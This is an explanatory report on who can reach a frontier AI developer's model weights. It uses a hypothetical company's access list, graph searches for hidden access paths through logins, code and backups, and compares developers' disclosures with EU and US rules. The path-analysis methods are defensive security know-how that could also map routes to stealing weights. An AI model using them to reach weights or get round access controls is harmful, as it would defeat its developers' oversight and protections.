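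| Scenario | Grants per month | Months kept | Holders | Holders needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield now | 4 | 10 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Grants double | 8 | 10 | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Grants double, removal speeds up | 8 | 5 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Removal as soon as work ends | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If Larkfield doubled its grants to eight a month and everyone kept access for exactly ten months, the list would grow from 40 to 80 people over ten months, because Larkfield would still be removing only four people a month during that time. After the first month the list would have 44 people, which might not worry anyone. Little's law doesn't apply during the change, so someone who divided 44 holders by eight grants a month would get 5.5 months and wrongly conclude that Larkfield had started removing people sooner.

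The average also doesn't show which grants cause the surplus. Suppose three of every four grants end on time, after three months, and the fourth lasts 31 months. The average is still ten months and Larkfield still has 40 holders, but all 28 surplus holders come from the quarter of grants that nobody removed on time. Larkfield would then gain little by trying to speed up every removal, and should look for the oldest grants instead.

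Removing access sooner is usually a better remedy than refusing requests. Larkfield could reduce its list to 20 by approving only two requests a month, but some people would be unable to do their work. Cutting the average time people keep access from ten months to five would also reduce the list to 20, and every holder could still finish three months of work.

### What to measure

Five measures can show whether surplus access is building up. For the first two figures below, we assume that everyone at Larkfield keeps access for exactly ten months and uses it only for the first three.

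| Measure | Larkfield's figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of permissions unused for 90 days | 16 of 40 (40%) | It misses work that ended recently |
| Median age of a current grant | 5 months | It falls when hiring speeds up |
| Time to remove a leaver | Median 1 day, longest 45 days | It misses accounts that nobody linked to the leaver |
| Share removed at the last review | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | A low share may mean a clean list or a careless review |
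| Open exceptions | 4, the oldest 14 months | The number falls if the company turns an exception into a rule |

The 90-day measure finds only 16 of the 28 surplus holders, because the other 12 stopped using their access less than 90 days ago. It is still the most useful of the five measures because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who needs access. Larkfield already tracks it for service accounts, where 18 of 60 permissions are unused.

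The median age of grants can fall even as the number of holders grows. If grants doubled, Larkfield would have 60 holders after five months, but the median age would have fallen from 5 months to 3.75 because so many grants would be new. A board that saw only the median would think the problem was shrinking. Larkfield should report the number of grants more than a year old alongside the median.

When employees leave, the longest delay in revoking access matters more than the median, because one former employee whose account still works for 45 days could copy the model many times.

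A single day's access list can't supply most of these figures because it doesn't record when each person got access. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), recommends keeping a history of every change to identities and permissions. If the history shows that someone lost several permissions and gained several others within a short time, that person has probably changed jobs. Larkfield could compare the history with its personnel records and investigate anyone who changed teams but lost no permissions.

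### How much access is surplus?

Researchers have rarely measured how much access people hold without needing it, because they would have to know what each person's job requires. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experienced specialists to estimate the share of permissions that are surplus in medium-sized and large organisations, and the average answer was 22.8%. This figure is the informed opinion of a small group, all in Germany, whom the researchers found through personal and professional contacts.

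Researchers can measure excess permissions more exactly in software, because its code shows which permissions it needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source "serverless" applications, which are made up of small programs that a cloud company runs on demand. They compared the permissions that developers had given each application with those its code used. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

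That average is less alarming than it looks, because slightly more than half of the applications had no surplus permissions, and much of the surplus came from wildcards, where a developer types an asterisk instead of naming permissions. One asterisk can grant all 106 actions in Amazon's storage service. The study covers programs rather than people and compares permissions with code at one moment, so it is better evidence of careless granting than of permissions accumulating over time.

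Two of its results still matter for model weights. Nearly 19% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker obtain further permissions. Where all the programs in an application shared one set of permissions, they had about 96 times as many as they needed, compared with 3.6 times where each program had its own set. Larkfield has five service accounts that more than one program uses, and it should check those first.

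### What access reviews find

In an access review, managers or system owners look through existing permissions at regular intervals and decide which to keep. Financial regulations and security standards often require these reviews. For one study in Kern's dissertation, a large European company provided the results of a quarterly review in which 855 reviewers had to make 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2%, and made no decision on the other 4.8%.

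Baumer and colleagues contrast the 1.2% removal share with the experts' estimate that about a fifth of permissions are surplus. If 22.8% had been surplus at this company, the reviewers would have removed at most one surplus permission in 18. But the experts were not describing this company, and reviewers there may already have removed the obvious cases in earlier reviews. A low removal share therefore doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

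Better evidence comes from checking the decisions themselves. The researchers trained a program to predict how other reviewers would have decided, and applied it to 36,181 decisions about one large system. It flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and company experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. In one case, a system administrator had approved permissions for two people who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager, who reviewed their other permissions, knew they had left and marked all of those for removal. The researchers set the program to flag only a few cases, so the 30 errors don't show how common errors were overall.

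People review access badly partly because the work is dull and outside their main job. Kern and colleagues' interviewees said some reviewers saw it as a punishment, and that in the worst case reviewers confirmed everything without looking. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov) identifies the scale and frequency of reviews, their technical complexity, and human error as difficulties. Some companies add to the workload by holding reviews every quarter, although they need only one a year, in case too few people take part.

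Baumer and colleagues tested whether preselected answers would help reviewers remove surplus permissions. They asked 102 students to review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department, half of them surplus, using a one-page description of what each team did. One group saw every permission already marked "accept", another saw "reject", and a third saw no preselected answer. Across all three groups, about 22% of the permissions left after the review were surplus, down from 50%. The "reject" group removed more permissions than the group with no preselected answer, an average of 77 compared with 67.5, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

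These students had better conditions than most real reviewers, with all the information they needed and no colleagues who would complain about a removal, but they still kept too many permissions. They took about eight seconds per decision on average, and the six fastest left the permissions less accurate than they had found them, by the researchers' measure.

Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Several of them work for Nexis, which sells access-review software, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the failings of ordinary reviews. However, the group published the data from the experiment, and a vendor would not hope for its main result, which was that a simple default didn't improve accuracy.

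Larkfield can't rely on a standard review to shorten its list. If reviewers removed 1.2% of its 40 holders each quarter, about one person would lose access every six months, while Larkfield made 24 new grants. But its task is much easier than most companies'. Netflix TechBlog's *Data Projects* (2026) describes a data warehouse with millions of tables, while Larkfield has 40 people and one especially valuable set of files. It could spend 15 minutes on each person every quarter, or ten hours in total. The person's current manager should say what the person last used the access for and when they will next need it.

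Reviewers should also be able to move someone to a narrower interface instead of removing their access, since RAND says most uses of model weights don't require flexible read access to all of them.

### Removing access that nobody uses

A company can also automatically remove permissions that nobody has used for a set period. In 2018, McPeak, a security engineer at Netflix, described a system that did this for applications. It recorded what each application did and removed unused permissions from its policy, without any work by the developers. He argued that manual review could not keep up as applications became more complex and developers worked faster.

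The effect on Larkfield's list would depend on how long access must go unused before it is removed. People use their access for three months, so a 90-day rule would remove it about six months after it was granted. With four grants a month, Larkfield would have 24 holders instead of 40. A 30-day rule would leave 16.

Short waiting periods interfere with rare but necessary tasks, such as restoring the weights from a backup. An engineer who tests this once a year would lose permission every year under a 90-day rule. A 400-day waiting period would let the engineer keep permission, but it would not reduce Larkfield's surplus, because people there already lose access after ten months.

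Larkfield can avoid this choice by treating the rare tasks separately. It could list them, name an owner for each and test the permissions on a schedule. For everyone else, it could switch a permission off before deleting it, so someone can restore it within minutes if the removal was a mistake. It could also let people who lose standing access request a time-limited grant when the task comes up again.

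A second weakness of automatic removal, which Kern points out, is that it misses unneeded permissions that are still in use. If Elena opens the weights out of curiosity once a month, her access looks necessary. So does the access of someone whose forgotten program reads the files every night, or of a thief using a former employee's account. Some employees who know about a 90-day rule may open a file every few weeks to keep their access. The company also needs complete logs, which some systems don't produce, and privacy laws may limit how closely it can monitor its staff.

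The rule also works badly for Larkfield's six approvers and three account administrators. An administrator may go months without changing who can read the weights but still need the power to do so in an emergency. Larkfield should decide how many of these nine people it needs on call and remove the others' permissions, even those used every week.

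## Why can more people reach the weights than the access list shows?

A review can take names off Larkfield's access list, but it can't find people who can reach the weights without being on the list. Suppose Farid helps run the company's login system. He has no permission to open the weights, so a reviewer would have no reason to check him. But he can register a new security key for Asha's account, log in as her and read the files.

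A chain of steps like this is an access path. Effective access means all identities with at least one access path to the weights. Listed access means only the identities that official records show as permitted to reach them. At Larkfield, 40 people have listed access and 65 have effective access.

### Drawing access as a graph

Paths are easier to find on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In Larkfield's graph, the points are its identities, groups, programs, machines and stored copies of the weights. An arrow from one point to another means that the first has some power over the second.

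| Arrow | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can act as | Use another identity's permissions | Farid can log in as Asha |
| Can administer | Change the settings of a group or machine | Carla can add people to the reader group |
| Can change the code of | Decide what a program does | An engineer can edit the inference program |
| Can read | Open a stored copy of the weights | Asha can read the central store |

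Logging in creates an arrow that is easy to overlook. When Asha logs in to a machine, it keeps a temporary credential so that she doesn't have to prove her identity for every request. Anyone who controls the machine can then act as Asha. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a study from Microsoft, therefore drew an arrow from the machine to the account, although most people would think of the account as using the machine.

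Larkfield can collect most of its arrows from existing records. The permission system lists groups and roles, the code store shows who can change each program, and login records show which accounts have used which machines. The inventory of copies shows where the paths end.

### Finding everyone with a path

Once Larkfield has the graph, a program can work backwards from the weights:

1. Mark every stored copy of the weights.
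2. Find every arrow that ends at a marked point, and mark the point where it starts.
3. Repeat step 2 for the newly marked points until a round marks nothing new.
4. List the marked identities, and match accounts to people so that someone with two accounts counts once.
5. Compare the result with the official list.
6. For each person who isn't on the list, print the shortest path so that someone can check it.

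In the opening example, the first round marks Asha, because she can read the weights. The second marks Farid, because he can act as Asha. If Farid's manager can log in as Farid, the third round marks the manager too.

The search is fast because the program examines each arrow only once, so doubling the number of arrows roughly doubles the time. Checking the printed paths takes more effort, since some will depend on an old record or a permission that no longer works.

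### Larkfield's 65 people

Larkfield's first graph covers the central store and the programs and staff that serve it. It leaves out the people who administer the training and inference machines. The company reports them separately, as "at least 45", and hasn't yet matched their names against the list. The search marks both service accounts and people, but the table counts only people.

| Who | People | Access path | Can act alone if code changes need a second approval |
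|---|---|---|---|
| On the official list | 40 | Their own permissions | 40 |
| Identity administrators | 6 | Can act as a reader by resetting the reader's login | 6 |
| Engineers | 10 | Can change code that runs under an authorised service account | 0 |
| Host operators | 6 | Can act as the release account by starting jobs on its machines | 6 |
| Backup administrators | 3 | Can administer a machine that decrypts backups to test them | 3 |
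| **Total** | **65** | | **55** |

Fifteen engineers control the inference program, and five of them are already on the list because they have the reader role. The other ten don't have permission to open the weights themselves, but the program they control does. The host operators are in a similar position, because the jobs they start run under an account that can read the weights.

None of these 25 people has broken a rule, and each needs their permissions for their work. The access list leaves them out because it records only who may open the weights, and their permissions cover logins, code, jobs and backups.

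To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats all 40 listed people as able to use their access without help, whatever their grade. A stricter graph would include only people who could take the whole model alone. These are the 12 readers, the three listed account administrators, who could add themselves to the reader group, and all 25 unlisted people, whose paths lead to complete copies. That also makes 40 people, but only 15 of them are on the official list.

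A shorter list doesn't always mean fewer people with access. If Larkfield took the reader role away from the five engineers who have it, the list would fall from 40 people to 35, but effective access would stay at 65 because all five could still reach the weights by changing the inference program.

### Paths that need two people

The search above marks any point that has even one arrow into a marked point, so ordinary arrows can't represent a change that needs two people. If Larkfield requires a second engineer to approve every change to the inference program, a graph with one ordinary arrow for writing and another for approving would wrongly show that either engineer could make a change alone.

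The graph therefore needs "and" conditions. Larkfield can add a point called "approved change", with one arrow from the people who may write changes and another from those who may approve them. The point can be reached only when one person writes the change and a different person approves it.

The program has to search forwards, once for each person, because a backward search doesn't track whether the same person meets both conditions. Each search marks everything that person can control, opens an "and" point if the marked accounts satisfy both conditions, and continues until nothing new opens. If it reaches the weights, the person can act alone. Larkfield needs 65 of these searches, which reach the weights for 55 people and fail only for the ten unlisted engineers.

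The forward search also finds people who can supply both approvals. Farid can reset any employee's login, so he could write a change as one engineer and approve it as another, and the approval record would show two names. Requiring a second approval for code changes therefore does little to limit Larkfield's six identity administrators, so resetting a login needs a second approval too. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures lists change management and two-party authorisation as separate protections. A developer needs both because a path to the weights can run through a program or a person.

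The ten engineers still belong in the total of 65, since any two of them could reach the weights together. There are 45 such pairs. If only two of the ten could approve changes, there would be 17. Larkfield could extend the search to all 2,080 pairs among the 65 people, but there are 43,680 groups of three. No known method quickly finds the smallest group that can reach the weights in every graph with "and" conditions, so a company may have to stop at pairs.

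### Could a permission leak later?

The search shows who can reach the weights with today's permissions, but permissions change as owners share files and administrators create accounts. Larkfield might also want to know whether any series of allowed changes could give a particular person access.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every possible permission system. They described a system as a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each file. Each cell lists the rights that person or program has over that file. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a few basic operations, such as adding a right or creating a file. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right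 to read it.

A right leaks if some series of commands could put it in a cell that didn't have it before. Owners are often meant to share their rights, so a leak isn't necessarily bad. Harrison and colleagues suggested first removing the trusted people from the table, then checking whether the right could still leak.

Their proof uses a permission system to simulate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The researchers gave each square of the tape its own row in the table, used rights to record the symbol on that square and the machine's current state, and wrote a command for each possible step. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict whether that right would leak could therefore always predict whether a Turing machine would reach its final state, which mathematicians already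 knew no procedure can do.

The result rules out a single method that works for every system, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular company's system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they admitted that such systems weren't very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about how hard these one-operation systems are to analyse.

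Real computers can't hold an endless tape, so the question can be answered in principle, but not necessarily in a useful amount of time. Harrison and colleagues showed that even for systems that can't create new files or accounts, the problem belongs to a class for which every known method can take exponentially long.

Larkfield's graph avoids most of this difficulty by treating any change someone can make as already made. Carla isn't in the reader group, but she can add herself, so the graph already shows her with a path to the weights. This assumes the worst about every administrator, but it turns an open-ended question about future changes into a search that finishes.

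### Taking, granting and conspiring

The take-grant model uses a similar idea with exact rules. Researchers developed it in response to the 1976 result and kept the rules simple enough for a computer to analyse. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, recounts that Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, described a system for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

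The model has four rules:

- **Take.** If Ben has a "take" right over the backup program, and the program can read the weights, Ben can give himself the right to read them.
- **Grant.** If Asha has a "grant" right over Ben, and she can read the weights, she can give Ben the right to read them.
- **Create.** Anyone can create a new point and hold rights over it.
- **Remove.** Anyone can delete rights that they hold over another point.

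Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, used these rules to distinguish sharing from theft. He defined a right as stolen if someone obtains it without any of its original holders granting it. He proved that theft is possible only if the thief can get a "take" right over someone who holds the right. If the thief is a passive object such as a file, some active user must also be able to pass rights to it. Asha's refusal to share the weights therefore doesn't protect them if Ben can get control of her account. Under Snyder's definition, obtaining the weights is still theft if someone tricks Asha into helping in another way, such as by granting a different right.

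Snyder also worked out the smallest number of people who must take part in passing on a right. For each person, his method finds the set of points from which that person can take rights or to which they can grant them. Rights can usually pass between two people whose sets overlap. The minimum is the fewest sets that can cover the whole path, plus any people in the middle who have to act because neither neighbour can move the right past them.

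The number of people who must work together to use a path helps a company decide which paths to fix first. At Larkfield, once code changes need a second approval, 55 people can act alone and ten need a partner. If a path required five people to conspire, the company could reasonably leave it until later.

One person carries out each take-grant rule, so the basic model can't directly represent an approval that needs two people. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the model in other ways and used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. It concluded that a suitably extended model could find security flaws in practice.

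### Removing the arrows that matter most

Larkfield's 25 unlisted people reach the weights through only four group permissions, each a single arrow on the graph, so Larkfield could deal with those four permissions instead of with each person separately.

| Arrow | People who would lose their only path | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can change the inference program | 10 | Updates to the program |
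| Identity administrators can act as readers | 6 | Replacing a reader's lost security key |
| Host operators can act as the release account | 6 | Manual releases |
| Backup administrators can administer the test machine | 3 | Manual backup tests |

Removing all four arrows would reduce effective access from 65 to 40. Removing only three would not be enough, because the four groups' paths share no arrows. A theorem about networks generalises this. The smallest number of arrows that must be removed to cut every path to the weights always equals the largest number of those paths that share no arrows. Standard software can find both numbers.

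The arrow that affects the most people isn't always the best one to remove. Larkfield has to update its inference program, so requiring a second approval for updates is better than removing that arrow. The company could much more easily stop host operators from starting their own jobs, by letting them run only releases that someone else has approved.

The program also has to check whether anyone has a second path to the weights. If two of the six host operators could also edit the inference program, removing the operators' arrow would cut off only four people. Larkfield should rerun the whole search after each proposed removal rather than add up the numbers in the table.

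### Heat-ray's test on a large organisation

Dunagan and colleagues built Heat-ray to find such arrows in graphs far too large for anyone to inspect. They were worried about intruders who take control of one machine, use the accounts logged in there to take control of others, and then repeat the process. They studied one organisation for eight and a half days in March 2007. Its 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups formed a graph of 351,919 points, connected by about 4.5 million arrows.

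The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. Starting from any one of 981 of them, an intruder could have taken control of more than 1,000 other machines, assuming that people kept logging in to the same machines. In a second test, the researchers assumed instead that nobody would repeat a login and that each machine would delete its temporary credential immediately. The median intruder could still reach more than 700 machines within a day.

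Heat-ray estimates how many shortest paths cross each arrow and looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large, separate parts. It proposes these removals to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them. A machine-learning program uses those decisions to estimate which other removals would interfere with people's work, and Heat-ray then proposes new removals.

| Stage | Machines, out of 1,000, from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others |
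|---|---|
| Before any changes | 981 |
| After one round | 453 |
| After ten rounds | 41 |

The fall from 981 to 41 is a 96% reduction. Much of the early improvement came from a few changes in the first round, when the researchers removed administrator rights from nine large groups and changed 69 automatic scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts.

Simpler rules did much worse. One rule ranked groups by their number of members times the number of machines they administered. It found 167 groups whose rights the organisation could remove, slightly more than Heat-ray's 160, but more than 500 of the 1,000 machines remained dangerous starting points. Combining it with a rule about powerful accounts still left more than 240 such machines. Group size is therefore a poor guide to which permissions matter, because it doesn't show where the paths lead next.

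The effort involved is harder to judge. Over ten rounds that took less than three hours in total, Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals and the reviewers accepted 1,745. That is about one second per proposal, so the reviewers can't have examined most of them closely. The three hours also exclude making the changes. The 96% measures the effect of the accepted changes on one organisation's graph, and other companies might find fewer changes that their staff could accept.

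Larkfield's problem is easier than Heat-ray's in one respect, because Larkfield can start from the weights and search backwards. Heat-ray was designed to protect hundreds of thousands of machines at once, so it had no single target. Larkfield should still copy Heat-ray's treatment of logins, because when someone who can read the weights logs in to a poorly protected machine, everyone who controls that machine gains a path to the weights.

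### Permissions in the cloud

Cloud systems add more kinds of arrow. For instance, someone who can start a new program and choose its service account can act as that account, even without permission to log in to it. Cloud rules can also require several conditions at once, such as a valid credential and a request from an approved network. The software that draws the graph has to combine all these rules to determine whether an arrow exists.

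Unneeded cloud permissions can create extra paths. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, for example, found some that could help an attacker obtain further permissions. Such a permission may look harmless on an access list because it doesn't refer to the weights, but on the graph it appears as an arrow to a more powerful identity.

A company can use records of past access to design better permissions. A program can group users who open similar data, then choose a shared policy for each group that leaves as few permissions unused as possible. Having fewer policies makes them easier to understand. But because they are based on past use, they may preserve access that someone used regularly without needing it.

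The security vendor SpecterOps (2025) argues that companies should use graphs to understand why paths arise, as well as to close them. The advice is sound, although SpecterOps has a commercial interest in it. If Larkfield removes the host operators' arrow but the next release system gives another team the same power, the number of people with effective access will soon return to 65.

### Reaching the model without its weights

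A graph needs a clear target, because a path to a running model isn't the same as a path to its weights. The contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 could use the model but did not gain access to its weights.

The contractors worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and they used the key to access models outside their assigned work. According to ai.rud.is, the requests went through the vendors' environment rather than Anthropic's public API. The Next Web reports that the access stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip. The weights were safe, but this was still a serious failure because Mythos Preview was running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

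Anthropic could draw this path as a chain from the contractors to a data-collection platform, then to the key, and then to the running model. The chain does not continue to a stored copy of the weights, so a search that starts from the stored weights would miss the contractors.

Even a graph of routes to the running model would probably have missed this path before the incident, because the path depended on a platform flaw that nobody at Anthropic had recorded. Bloomberg reported that the forum members had used Mythos, and according to Fortune, they guessed its location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. No permission system could show that they had this information. Public accounts don't establish whether the forum members were connected to the contractors with the key.

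### What the graph misses

A graph gives a minimum estimate of effective access, because the software can follow only the connections that someone has recorded, and intruders may have other routes.

**Unknown flaws.** Larkfield can't draw an arrow for a software flaw that nobody has found, but it can measure the damage one would do. It can assume that an outsider controls one program, add the arrow and run the search again. Repeating this for every program that handles outside data gives the number of programs that would open a path to the weights if compromised. That number should fall over time, even if the number of people with effective access stays the same.

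**Unrecorded credentials.** Software can search messages and shared documents for text that looks like a credential. For each credential found, Larkfield should add arrows to the graph from everyone who can read the text to the account it opens, and keep them there until it has cancelled the credential. It should also record how many credentials each search finds, since a steady supply suggests that more will turn up.

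**Physical access.** A technician who can open a server may have no account, and so would not appear on a graph built from login records. Larkfield can add the people listed in its machine inventory by hand. Visitors, delivery staff and anyone who handled the hardware before it arrived are much harder to include.

It is better to leave persuasion out of the graph, because almost anyone could try to deceive, bribe or threaten a colleague. If every such possibility became an arrow, nearly everyone in the company would have a path to the weights and the count would be useless. The graph can still show how many people an outsider would have to win over. Any one of the 55 people who can act alone would be enough.

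The records can also be wrong. Dunagan and colleagues noted that their data came from periodic scans, which could miss recent changes, and that a machine under an intruder's control could report false settings. They took login records from the central login service because a compromised machine couldn't alter those. Larkfield should do the same wherever it can, and report the age of its oldest data next to the count.

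New machines can quickly make a graph out of date. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers whose security is at different stages of development. Larkfield should therefore repeat the search on a regular schedule and whenever it adds a provider.

The best way to check whether the graph is complete is to have someone else look for paths. Suppose Larkfield hires testers who haven't seen the graph, and they find ten working paths to a harmless test file that the company stores and protects the same way as the weights. If seven of the ten were already on the graph, its measured coverage is 70%. With so few paths, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. It may well be towards the lower end, because testers tend to find the easier paths, which a company is also most likely to have recorded.

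A good graph is itself dangerous because it shows an intruder how to reach the weights. Dunagan and colleagues could analyse only one organisation in detail because the data was so sensitive. Larkfield should protect the graph as carefully as the systems it describes, and keep a separate count of the people who can read it. The board needs only the totals: 40 people on the list, 65 with a path to the weights, and 55 who could still act alone if code changes needed a second approval.

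## What do AI companies disclose, and what do the rules require?

Larkfield's board can see that 65 people have a path to the weights, but outsiders have no such figure for any real developer. None of the main safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI gives the number of people who can reach the company's weights, and the main laws don't require companies to publish one. Companies mostly describe their controls instead. For example, they may disclose that two people must approve each request for access, but not how many people can make one.

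### Anthropic's ten controls

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten "notable security controls" for its weights. Five, including second approval and hourly re-authentication, govern logins and permissions, and two limit where data can go. The other three allow only approved programs to run on employees' devices, put barriers between more and less sensitive networks, and centrally monitor for unusual activity.

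These are sensible protections, but the list doesn't show whether 12 people or 1,200 can copy the weights. The one-hour login limit is almost the only figure in it. Anthropic does publish some figures about its internal security, though. In the same report, it says that an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the coding agent's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees.

Without figures, outsiders can't judge progress either. In an October 2024 announcement, still posted on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) set out a plan to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" and to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights. Neither appears among the ten controls, and in 2026 the company was still reducing standing access. The work was therefore unfinished, but outsiders can't tell whether it was 10% or 90% complete. In the same announcement,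 Anthropic admitted that it had finished some model evaluations three days late, a delay it could state exactly because its policy had set a measurable deadline.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic aims to protect its weights against most attackers, but its February report excludes three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
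- sophisticated insiders

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer could yet defend against state attackers and sophisticated insiders. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it blocks other ways of getting a powerful model, such as training an imitation on the model's answers.

thezvi objects to the exclusion of states, because the theft of Anthropic's most capable unreleased model would be extremely bad. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the limit instead of promising protection it can't provide. But the exclusions make a headcount more important. If a company doesn't promise to stop a state that bribes or threatens its staff, outsiders have all the more reason to ask how many people the state could approach.

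### What the redactions hide, and from whom

Anthropic removed one whole appendix from the public version of its February report. It said it removed text from its April report on Mythos Preview if the text would make misuse more likely, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Commercial secrecy is harder to accept as a reason for withholding the number of people with access to model weights, since a high number could embarrass a company without helping a rival.

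Many people inside Anthropic can read material that the public can't. Technical employees could see the passages removed from the April report, and Anthropic asked its internal reviewers whether each removal was appropriate. Anthropic shares the full version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap with every full-time employee, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

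The evaluation organisation METR read everything removed from Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and commented on whether the company was right to withhold it. A reviewer with the same access could likewise check a headcount and report whether the company had a good reason to keep it private.

In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but thezvi notes that it didn't use this power for the August report. Outside review may soon be harder to avoid, because Anthropic plans in its July 2026 policy to have at least one independent expert review its risk reports once AI doubles the pace of AI progress, or once the company expects it to. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold. The policy was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). The company expects to publish a risk report every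 three to six months, so the next should appear by February 2027.

### The October 2026 goals

Anthropic's updated roadmap has one broad security goal, due by 1 July 2027. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that would make its weights and training systems harder to attack. The goal doesn't specify how many improvements are on the list or how many would count as a strong majority, so outsiders will have to rely on Anthropic's own account of whether it succeeded. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

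A separate project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on live traffic, and began digitally signing all the text that its models process internally. The signatures have exposed one harmless error. The checks could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model, but they wouldn't show who can copy the weights.

Anthropic also promised to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. It will cover who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Such evaluators would be well placed to check a count of who has access to model weights.

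### What other developers publish

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for least-privilege access and regular audits by outside security specialists. The framework and OpenAI's descriptions of AccessManager explain fairly well how an employee requests access, but they don't disclose how many employees have it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends a level for each capability and leaves the details to RAND's report. The original version, from May 2024, was more specific about who could access the weights. At one of its levels, nobody outside the core research team could open the raw weights alone unless the company granted an exception for a business need.

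Meta came closest to stating how many people would have access. Under its February 2025 framework, it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts". Neither phrase sets an upper limit, so Meta could double either group without breaking its promise. In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed only that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

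"Not stated" in this table refers to those frameworks and to the company documents discussed in earlier sections.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "A small number" for the riskiest models | Not stated |
| Grades of access | Roles, with no breakdown | Roles with different approval rules | Core research team and others (2024) | Core team or a few experts | Not stated |
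| Temporary grants | Yes, no figures | Yes, no figures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Software accounts | Fewer than before, no figures | A goal for AI agents, no figures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Partners' staff | Security rules, no figures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Independent checks | Outsiders have read some removed text | Framework calls for outside audits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

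A company with an empty row, such as Google, may have excellent records of who can open its models. But customers and governments can't distinguish it from a company that has never counted the people with access.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware they run on. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights, and Meta refused to sign.

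The code's security appendix is the closest of these rules to requiring a count. For weights that a company hasn't released, it asks the company to:

- keep an internal register of every device and location that stores them
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and audit those authorisations at least every six months
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces without special protection
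- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access or could reasonably obtain it

A company may replace a security measure with another that achieves the same aim. It must describe its measures to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive details.

A company that follows the appendix will have most of the records it needs for a headcount. At Larkfield, the register would cover the 6,040 hosts, and the six-monthly audit would cover the 40 people on the access list and the 20 service accounts. The audit could still miss the 25 people who can reach the weights without authorisation to open them. The rule on background checks is wider because it also applies to people who could obtain access to systems that manage permissions, so it should include Larkfield's six identity administrators. If the code applied the same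 wording to the six-monthly audit, companies would have to look for effective access as well as listed access.

The rule that limits how many people have access sets no specific maximum. Larkfield could satisfy it by showing that it had considered who needed direct access and refused some requests. The AI Office would judge whether 12 direct readers is too many.

### What American laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for keeping insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. Promising a particular control therefore creates a binding duty, which a company can avoid by writing in general terms. For example, "We limit access to staff who need it" would describe Larkfield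 equally well whether its access list had 40 people or 400.

The law allows companies to remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover a headcount later if the company had written one down.

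SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft if the thief hasn't yet used the model. The European code is stricter here, as its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

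New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely. Both states require companies to publish a framework that covers the security of weights, but neither requires a count of who has access to them. Companies in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

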